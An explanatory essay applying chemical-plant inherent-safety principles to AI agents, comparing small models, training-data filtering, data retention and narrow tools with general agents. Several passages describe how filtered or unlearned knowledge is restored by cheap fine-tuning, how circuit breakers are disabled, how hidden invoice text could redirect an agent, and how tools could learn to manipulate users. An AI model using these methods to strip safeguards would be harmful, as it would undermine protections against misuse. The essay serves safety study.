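Dividing a long task into short parts also helps if each part is checked. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has to run about 56 steps, on average, to complete a 20-step task if it starts over after each failed attempt. If a checker examines the work after every four steps and the model repeats only the part that failed, the average falls to about 25. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every error and that nothing irreversible happens before then. The checker is also an added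 safeguard, so the small model may be adequate only because of equipment that Kletz would have hoped to avoid.

Siraj and Barbati tested their arithmetic on 15 models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, the model kept a running total as a customer added and removed items. In the other, it had to issue the right software command for each change to a customer's five orders, such as sending one order to the same city as another. Each model attempted 15 sequences of 150 steps per task. The most reliable model made about one error in 2,000 steps on the running total, but one in 80 on the order changes.

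They were mainly interested in energy. If a model uses energy r per step, it uses rL/S per completed task, counting the failed attempts. A small model uses less per step but repeats more work as tasks get longer. For a less reliable model a and a more reliable model b, the advantage changes hands at the crossover length

L* = ln(r_b/r_a) / ln(ρ_b/ρ_a)

If the 95% model uses a tenth as much energy per step as the 99% model, the 99% model uses less energy per completed task beyond about 56 steps. In the running-total task, a model with 1 billion parameters used the least energy for one or two steps, one with 3 billion for up to about 100 steps, and one with 8 billion beyond that. In the account task, the largest model used the least energy beyond 50 to 60 steps. On running totals of 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per completed task as one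 with 8 billion.

The formula's prediction fell within the margin of error for 72 of the 88 observed energy crossovers, though the formula was tested on the same runs used to set it up. The formula is also based on a constant error rate, but several mid-sized models made their errors later in the running-total task than a constant rate would produce.

A small model can use less energy in total on short tasks because it uses less per step, but it has no similar advantage in reliability. If both models' failures are equally harmful, the more reliable model does less accidental harm at every task length, so the energy crossover does not show where the smaller model becomes safer. A designer therefore has to set the required reliability first, then look for the smallest model that meets it.

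That requirement can be demanding, as the pilot shows. The table gives the approximate length of task that each of five of the models could complete on the first attempt 90% of the time. The figures for running totals are Siraj and Barbati's, and those for account changes are calculated from the per-step reliabilities they measured.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Running total (steps) | Account changes (steps) |
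|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 52 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 112 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 | 72 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 230 | 9 |

A model that is good enough for one kind of clerical work can be very bad at a similar-sounding kind, and its size is only a rough guide to how well it will do. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma could keep a running total for longer than the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral was slightly more reliable on account changes than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which could presumably manage longer tasks.

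### Do parameters measure the hazard?

A tonne of chlorine stays equally toxic from year to year, but models of a given size can be more capable each year as developers improve their training methods and data. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) expressed this as capability density, N̂/N, where N is the number of parameters in a model and N̂ is the number that a fixed series of reference models would need to achieve the same score. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion released about four months earlier.

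Among the 29 models that Xiao and colleagues studied, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year. A rule that limited an agent to 10 billion parameters would, a year later, allow abilities that had required more than 100 billion at the start. The rate depends on which tests the researchers use, but any substantial growth steadily weakens a fixed limit on parameters.

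A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from capital cities to the founding years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. A model cannot infer the founding year of an obscure museum from other facts, so it has to store the date in its parameters. Earlier experiments estimated that each parameter can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits.

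Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting the method also changed Li's estimates of the size of commercial models several-fold. But in every check they tried, they still found no improvement over time. They call the densing-law paper "very suspect" without explaining why, although they agree that models of a given size have improved, often dramatically, on tests of skills such as coding.

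A limit on parameters therefore restricts the number of stored facts more effectively than it restricts skill, but it doesn't control which facts the model stores. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters can store 2.5 gigabytes, while instructions for doing something dangerous might fill a few pages. As a separate way of minimizing, developers can choose which knowledge to leave out. However, an agent with a search tool can look up much of what its model has not stored.

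Size also affects whether a model's mistakes are consistent, like those of a clerk who always reads a 7 as a 1, or vary from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting the same questions to a model at least 30 times. It divided the total error into bias², which comes from the model's typical answer, and variance, which comes from the scatter around that answer. Within one family of models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Errors also became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took.

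Consistent errors are easier to discover in testing, which slightly favours smaller models on hard tasks, but those models still get more of the hard questions wrong. Software can reduce inconsistent errors by querying a model several times and averaging the answers, since the average of E answers has 1/E of the variance. Averaging doesn't help once an agent has acted on its first answer and cannot undo the action.

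Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that a medium-sized model is best for detecting attacks. They suggest that a large model tends to correct abnormal input, much as a fluent reader passes over a misprint, and so loses the evidence of tampering. Scores on a safety assessment peaked at an intermediate size in their comparison of 12 models. This is weak evidence for a general law, because the models may differ in much besides size and the predicted peak depends on a formula that Tan and colleagues assumed. If they are right, though, neither the smallest nor the largest model would be best for detecting attacks on an agent.

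### Many small tanks, many small models

Dividing 40 tonnes of MIC equally among ten separate tanks would limit a leak from any one tank to 4 tonnes. A fire that reached all ten could still release all 40 tonnes, and there would be more valves and joints that could leak.

Small models do not add up the way quantities of a chemical do. Ten models with 3 billion parameters each are not equivalent to one with 30 billion. If a job includes a step that none of them can do, running them side by side does not supply the missing skill. In that respect, dividing up ability is a better safety measure than dividing up chemicals.

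Repeated attempts help when a model can do a task occasionally. If one attempt to break into a network has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance that at least one will work. Small models can also share a complex task. Belcak and colleagues defend them partly by arguing that agents can break complicated work into subtasks simple enough for a small model. A criminal could use the same method if a person or a more capable model can draw up the plan.

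An unreliable model is also less of a problem for an attacker than for an honest user. A company suffers whenever a failed run sends money to the wrong supplier, but an attacker whose break-in fails has usually lost only a little time and electricity, and can try again. The eightfold difference in failed runs could therefore rule out the smaller model for paying invoices without making it much less useful to an attacker.

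Recent attacks show how much the cost and number of attacks matter. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said AI had made attackers faster and more persistent while reducing their costs. It put this down largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. Anybody can download an open model's parameters. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no new capability.

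The NCSC called these models cheap and open, but such models are not necessarily small, so its report is better evidence about the cost of attacks than about model size. The NCSC also still thought ability mattered. The following month, it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models was changing the risk for all organizations.

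A closer counterpart to a plant's inventory would be what a model can do in each run, combined with how many runs someone can afford. A smaller model can do less per run but can make more runs affordable. If it costs a tenth as much to run, the same budget covers ten times as many runs. Siraj and Barbati make a similar point about energy, warning that people may use more AI if it becomes cheaper.

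Failures can also spread across a group of small models, as a fire can across a group of tanks. If a company fine-tunes ten specialist models from the same original, they could all inherit the same weakness. Li found that related models give the same wrong answers to obscure questions so often that shared errors can help to identify a model's relatives. Specialist models from different developers might fail more independently, but the company would then have ten unfamiliar models to test. Siraj and Barbati leave open how reliable a system is when several agents depend on one another.

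### The five questions

Suppose the company with the invoice agent replaces its large general-purpose model with a 3-billion-parameter model that sorts invoices just as reliably. Whether this makes the agent inherently safer depends on the hazard. One hazard is that an outsider could take over the agent and use its skills to attack the company's network. The company can compare the two models by testing them on those skills. Such tests are imperfect but more informative than parameter counts. Another hazard is mistaken payments, which the new model doesn't reduce because its error rate is no lower.

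Switching to the smaller model reduces the hazard from the model's skills rather than adding a barrier against it, because the system no longer has the large model's ability to attack networks. This holds only if the company removes the large model completely and does not keep it for difficult invoices.

A smaller model reduces the worst-case harm when that harm depends on skills the model lacks. If every filter and instruction fails, an outsider who takes control has a less capable model to attack with. But an agent that can make payments could still lose everything in the account, because emptying an account takes very little skill.

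Switching back to a larger model may be as easy as editing one line in a settings file. The limit would be more permanent if the agent ran on a device with too little memory for a large model and no connection to one elsewhere. That comes close to installing a smaller tank in a chemical plant, except that next year's models may be more capable with the same amount of memory.

The hazard may also move elsewhere. If the small model is less reliable on real invoices than it was in testing, suppliers will receive wrong payments and the clerks will have to correct them. Clerks who lose patience with the model may start pasting invoices into a public chatbot, which runs on a larger model than the one the company removed.

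## Minimize: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer worried about a particular kind of misuse can leave the relevant knowledge out of a model of any size. In this case the inventory is the hazardous knowledge, and the developer reduces it by filtering the model's training text.

### Never learning and withholding

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous topic from this collection before training begins, so they have no effect on the model's parameters.

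Refusal training and unlearning come after pretraining, when the dangerous facts are already in the parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that a few steps of fine-tuning can defeat current unlearning methods. Filtering therefore differs from refusal training in the same way that the invoice agent without the bank password differs from the one with it.

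### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by pretraining several models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that might help somebody develop a biological weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the topic. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a further check. A classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, could then examine the rest. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the total. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that were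 harmless. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

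The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about the same topic, which was meant to put the knowledge back. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps.

Circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, although the text was unrelated to hazardous biology. Since the text did not supply the missing facts, they must have been in the model's parameters all along. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

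But filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

This is a serious limitation for an agent that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. Their argument is less convincing when the material is hard to understand, because a model can also explain the documents it finds.

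### What a filter misses

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less strict classifier keeps more harmless text but also lets more dangerous text through. Even small amounts of text can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from the occasional French phrases in them.

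They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and knew slightly less biology.

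Rathi and Radford also tested the concern that filtering a subject out of the training data would prevent a model from learning to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, a token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. A model trained with whole documents filtered out did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

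Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the unwanted material but confined it to parameters they could delete. They reserved some parameters for biology, trained the model so that Wikipedia articles labelled as biology changed only those parameters, and set them to zero after training. This removed biology knowledge with less damage to other subjects than filtering did, although the model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, so labelling mistakes did less harm.

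### The price of putting knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computer time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and getting that text may be harder than the fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public collection of documents and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and that genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

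Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out sequences from viruses. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at tasks involving other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

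The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, as it had for Rathi and Radford, but the filtered models improved too. At predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, they gained about 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did. A developer who filters the same data for larger and larger models may therefore still get more of the unwanted ability each time.

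In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the knowledge harder to restore. They removed medical documents from the training text, then occasionally used some of them to train the model in the opposite direction from normal, in effect taking the step θ + η∇L(θ) instead of θ − η∇L(θ). This made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is about a twentyfold increase, but 2 million tokens is still only the text of perhaps 20 books.

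Filtering alone failed far sooner in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it lasted for hundreds of millions of tokens. The two studies used different models, subjects and measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which may depend partly on vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. Anyone who quotes a figure for how long filtering lasts has to say which measure it is based on.

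### Facts, skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

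The full training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing the material reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, leaving more than four-fifths of it.

According to Moonshot's explanation, summarized in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company extended its training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's training exercises. It removed both but kept the general programming exercises.

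Those exercises probably account for much of what remained. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read code closely, work out what it does with unexpected input, and try things until one works. Fixing the flaw takes much the same skill. Leaving out every mention of an isolated fact, such as an obscure museum's founding year, keeps a model from learning it, but a model that gets better at programming may work out how to attack a program even if its training data contains no examples of attacks.

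However, Kimi is not a clean test of this. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the company made its cuts after pretraining. K3 could already exploit some flaws, and the later exercises may have helped K3.1 Pro use security knowledge that K3 had learned. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to pretrain one model with the security material and another without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

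The protein models provide some contrasting evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of viruses out of the training data, performance fell mainly on those families and stayed largely the same on the rest. The models needed data on a particular family to do well on it, as we would expect of factual knowledge.

Filtering training data is least reliable for removing behavioural tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works better on technical knowledge because answering a technical question depends on facts found in only a few documents, while insulting somebody takes no precise knowledge.

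### Records and memories

Kletz's slogan, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", is literally true of stored data. In *Physicality Of Data And The Road To Inherently Safer Computing*, Kruger (2021) compared the software industry to the chemical industry of 1978, when hazard control was an afterthought. Kruger co-founded a company that sells data security, but the comparison does not depend on its products.

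Suppose a company records all 2,000 conversations its customer-service agent has each day. If it keeps the records for five years, it holds about 3.65 million. If it deletes them after 30 days, it holds 60,000, which is the most a thief could copy at once. A thief who goes unnoticed can also copy new records as they arrive. If the company adds r records a day and keeps each for T days, a thief who goes unnoticed for D days can take at most r(T + D) records. Over 90 days, that is 240,000 records with 30-day retention and about 3.8 million with five-year retention. The calculation closely resembles the one for a phosgene generator.

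Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of notes that the software saves from one session and adds to the model's input in later ones. An agent that sorts invoices may need to keep a supplier's account number, but it doesn't need the email in which the supplier blamed a delay on an illness. An outsider who tricks the agent into revealing its notes will learn about the illness only if the software saved it.

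Unlike chlorine, data can be copied, so a company that deletes its main records may still have them in backups, in error logs or with a contractor. Fine-tuning a model on the records creates another kind of copy, which deleting the records does not remove. The number of records is also a poor measure of their sensitivity, since one medical history can do more harm than a thousand delivery addresses.

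### Applying the five questions

Stored records are the closest equivalent to a chemical inventory. The company can count them, and deleting them removes the hazard instead of guarding it, so the worst possible theft is smaller even if every password and alarm fails. An administrator can later lengthen the retention period, but that doesn't bring back deleted records. The main drawback is that investigators may need old records to find out what an agent did wrong.

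Filtering out facts also reduces a hazard, but this hazard is harder to measure because tests give only a lower bound on how much a model has learned. *Deep Ignorance* and its successors also relied on harmless substitutes for the dangerous knowledge. By contrast, the method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and adds a barrier by training the model to refuse unless the company's software inserts a special marker. That may work well for a model on the company's own servers, but anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model with software that inserts the marker.

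Filtering lowers the worst-case harm only when the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere. Even with every safeguard off, a filtered model can't supply a fact it never learned, but it can use one that a user or a search tool provides. Moonshot's cuts made successful hacking less frequent but didn't limit the damage a successful attack could do.

Fine-tuning can restore the knowledge that filtering left out of a model, just as a drained tank can be refilled. If the parameters are private, outsiders can do this only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Once the parameters are public, anyone with the right text and perhaps $100 can try.

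An attacker can also switch to another model that still has the dangerous capability. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can search. This would preserve its legitimate uses, but the database would need protection. Filtering tools can also be misused. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that they can remove historical events or political viewpoints as readily as dangerous biology, and that tampering with public data can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

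## Substitute: replacing general agents with narrow tools

An agent built on a filtered general model can still use its remaining skills for almost any task. Substitution goes further than filtering by replacing the agent with a more limited tool that does the same job. Chemical manufacturers have often replaced dangerous materials and reactions, but some of the replacements turned out to have serious hazards of their own.

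### Acrylates and refrigerants

Acrylate esters are ingredients of paints and adhesives. Manufacturers used to make them by the Reppe process, which combines acetylene, carbon monoxide and an alcohol. Hendershot writes that operators had to handle acetylene, which is flammable and reactive; carbon monoxide, which is flammable and toxic; hydrogen chloride, which is toxic and corrosive; and nickel carbonyl, which is toxic and may cause cancer. Most manufacturers now start from propylene instead.

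Reppe process: acetylene + carbon monoxide + alcohol → acrylate ester

Propylene process: propylene + oxygen → acrylic acid + water, then acrylic acid + alcohol → acrylate ester + water

Propylene burns, so the plant still needs fire protection, and Hendershot calls the newer process inherently safer but doesn't call it safe. But both routes yield the same ester, so a paint maker has no reason to care which one the supplier used.

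Substitution worked less well for refrigerants. Early refrigeration systems ran on ammonia, flammable hydrocarbons, or sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are far less toxic. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they are so stable, but that stability also lets them drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments began phasing them out in the late 1980s. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, a flammable hydrocarbon. Their designers returned to a hazard they understood and reduced it by using as little as 120 grams.

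A regrettable substitution replaces one hazard with another that proves as bad or worse. The risk is greatest when engineers know the old hazard well and have little data on the new one, because they can mistake a lack of evidence of harm for safety. Makers of brake cleaner once gave up the solvent dichloromethane because of its environmental effects and replaced it with n-hexane, which turned out to damage nerves. A substitution can also pass the hazard to other people. N-vinyl formamide is safer to use than the nerve poison acrylamide, but the workers who make it have to handle hydrogen cyanide.

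The first question in a design checklist from AIChE (2019) is whether the hazardous process or product is necessary at all. Alternative chemistry comes after that. The same question applies to AI. For example, a company whose suppliers entered their invoices in a web form with fixed fields might not need a model to read them.

### Four substitutes for an agent

A company that does need AI can choose which parts of a general agent to give up. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most loss-of-control disasters.

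| Substitute | Example for invoices | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific model | A model that reads the supplier, amount and date from an invoice | Skills unrelated to the task | The one skill, and its errors |
| AI-written code | A program that a model writes once and people check before it runs | The model, while the program is running | Mistakes in the program |
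| Question-answering system | A chatbot that recommends which invoices to pay but cannot log in to the accounts | Every action except answering | Broad ability, and people who act on the answers |
| Predictor without goals | A system that estimates the probability that an invoice is forged | Any preference about what happens next | Broad knowledge, and whatever software uses the estimates |

A task-specific model can produce only the outputs its task requires, whereas a small general model can still attempt any request, however badly. For example, a model that reads invoices and can output only a supplier, an amount and a date cannot write an email, even if an invoice contains instructions to write one. Developers can build such a model by training it on a limited set of examples, or by distillation, which trains it to reproduce a larger model's answers on one task. Fine-tuning a general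 chatbot on invoices is not enough, because the chatbot keeps most of its other skills.

### Writing the program once

For repetitive work, a company can use a general model to write a program and then run the program without the model. *Compiled AI* (2026) compares this approach with calling a model for every transaction. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens once, while each model call took 552, so the code used fewer tokens in total after about 17 transactions. At a million transactions a month, the estimated total cost was $555 for the code and $22,000 for the model calls. The code was also about 450 times faster.

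The compiled programs completed 384 of 400 test tasks, each of which required choosing the right function and filling in its inputs. All 16 failures happened while the system was generating or checking the code, and every program that passed the checks ran correctly. Failing at this stage is better because the company finds out before any money moves. A full agent would probably cost more than the single model calls in this test, since it may call its model dozens of times for one transaction.

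Part of the gain comes from no longer letting the model decide the order of work. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops and branches belong in ordinary code because they have to run exactly as written. For example, a program that loops over every invoice in a folder reaches the last one every time, while a model given the same task may stop early or process one twice. Even a model that is 99.5% reliable at each step has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 invoices without an error. A better model would make these errors less likely but would not rule them out, as code does.

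*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one intermediate design, which keeps the agent but wraps it in software that fixes how its steps run. It cites an earlier study of six models on 19 tasks, in which agents usually called the same tools in the same order on every run but filled in the details differently. An invoice agent that did this might follow the right steps each time but pay a different amount. The wrapper alone did not make the runs fully repeatable, but adding a check that rejected badly formed plans before the agent called any tool did so in all four test conditions. The agents also completed more tasks and used fewer tokens, though whether they ran faster depended on the model.

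A repeatable program can still be wrong. If it pays the wrong supplier, it will do so every time, but that consistency makes the error easier to find in testing.

*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a way to gradually replace an agent with code. The agent does the work at first. Software then extracts sequences of steps that have worked reliably from records of the agent's runs and turns them into fixed programs. According to the paper, agent-run work uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. Hybrid workflows, which call a model only at set points to interpret or classify something, use 1,000 to 5,000, and finished code uses none. Invoices probably need a hybrid workflow because their layouts vary too much for simple code to read.

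The safety case for code resembles Kletz's argument that designers can recheck their work while operators get no second chance. The harmful actions a program can take are fixed when somebody writes it, so a reviewer can look for them once, without the pressure of approving 300 invoices a day. For example, hidden text in an invoice might cause an agent to change a supplier's bank details, but a program that only copies the amount into a box can't follow such an instruction.

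But reviewers miss things. The automatic safety check in *Compiled AI* caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs and rejected none of 20 harmless ones. With so few examples, the true detection rate could be from about 50% to 90%. Any general model that writes the code is still a hazard, but it doesn't need access to the company's bank account to write it.

### The tool-versus-agent dispute

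In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

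In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation. Given some data D, each finds the action A* that scores highest on a chosen measure P:

A* = the action A that maximizes P(A, D)

The tool then displays A* and the reasons for it, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to maximize P in the world. He expected that even a very advanced AI could work this way and be extremely useful.

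The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic. People want directions only so they can reach a destination, and an agent could take them there. Requiring a person to approve every action also limits how much faster the work can get, as Amdahl's law describes. If a tool takes 90 seconds to process an invoice and a clerk takes 30 seconds to approve the payment, even an instantaneous tool would make the work only four times faster (120/30).

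Having a person carry out a tool's recommendations doesn't necessarily make the system safer. Gwern points to computer-assisted chess tournaments. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Players later left most of the play to the programs but still contributed a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. By about 2007, as the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely overrule a tool also lose the skill to do so.

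But removing people also creates risks, as another of Gwern's examples shows. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour when faulty software sent a flood of unintended orders. Gwern uses the case to argue that fast-trading firms cannot practically have many people checking each decision, so they struggle to intervene when something goes wrong. The case is also a warning that narrow software can fail badly, since the program was ordinary code and not a general model.

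Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which examples to study, or try something and see what happens, learns more than one limited to a fixed set of data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by doing nothing but answering. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

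The proof is sound, but it covers only performance, not safety. A large tank can do whatever a small one can, but Kletz preferred small tanks because they hold less hazardous material that could leak.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed the case for tools further. It argued that people value AI for services such as driving a car or translating a document, and that no single service needs every ability. AI can also help develop the new services that customers will want, and the system that develops a product need not be part of it. General ability could then come from a growing collection of bounded services. Engineers could test each one separately, limit the information it receives, and have independent systems check each other's work. Drexler concluded that general, self-improving agents offer "no compelling value".

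His separation of development from product answers much of Gwern's argument about learning. AlphaGo explored in simulated games during training, and the finished program needs only a board position to suggest a move. Developers can build other tools the same way without letting the finished tool explore. The method works less well when a system can learn only by acting in the real world, or when conditions change faster than developers can retrain it.

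The leading AI companies were concentrating on general agents by 2025, according to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, but agents are not always the cheaper option. Code becomes cheaper than an agent once the same task has come up about 17 times, according to the figures in *Compiled AI*, so a company with thousands of similar invoices has a financial reason to prefer code. An agent is more attractive when every job is different, because the cost of writing each program can't be spread over repeated uses.

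Drexler has kept to his position. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that structured workflows can direct even superintelligent abilities without autonomous agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway. This is the main gap in his case. He gives good reasons to think agents are unnecessary for most purposes, but people also build things they don't need, and he himself expected somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevented it. Defenders may also want agents if attackers' agents act faster than a person can approve a response.

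Gwern's prediction about the market, even if correct, does not make agents safer. A company can agree with Gwern about where the industry is going and still decide that it does not need an agent to handle its invoices.

### A predictor without goals

Gwern challenges Karnofsky using Karnofsky's own example of a tool, Google Maps. Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. Drivers follow the directions, traffic changes, and the results influence the next version. Together, the product, company and drivers pursue the goal of increasing use of the service, although the software only displays routes. A question-answering system could likewise learn to manipulate people if its developers reward answers that users like.

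Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed to avoid this with Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. It would have no goals of its own, and its only actions would be answers. One part of the system generates theories T that could explain the data D. Another part answers a question x by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to simple theories that fit the data well:

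P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) P(T | D), summed over the theories T

If two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 40% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other, the average chance of harm is 20%. An ordinary model might use only the second theory and predict no harm, because its training doesn't penalize it for leaving out an equally good alternative.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned the proposal into a mathematical argument. Their system would record ordinary text as something a person said, separately from whether it is true. If a thousand people recommend a remedy online, the system learns that they recommended it, but still has to estimate whether it works. This should give it less reason to imitate people, including their urge for self-preservation. Training also never rewards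 the system for what happens after it answers, which rules out the kind of feedback that shapes Google Maps.

They define a dangerous predictor as one that would cause a specified harm with more than an acceptable probability, even with a filter on its answers. Their central result limits the chance of producing one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among all possible predictors with the same score on the training objective, some proportion are dangerous. R is the largest such proportion at any score, and C is the factor by which training could raise it. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in training favours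 such coordination. These arguments are plausible but depend on assumptions about a system whose design is incomplete. For example, the paper specifies what the step that labels the text must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

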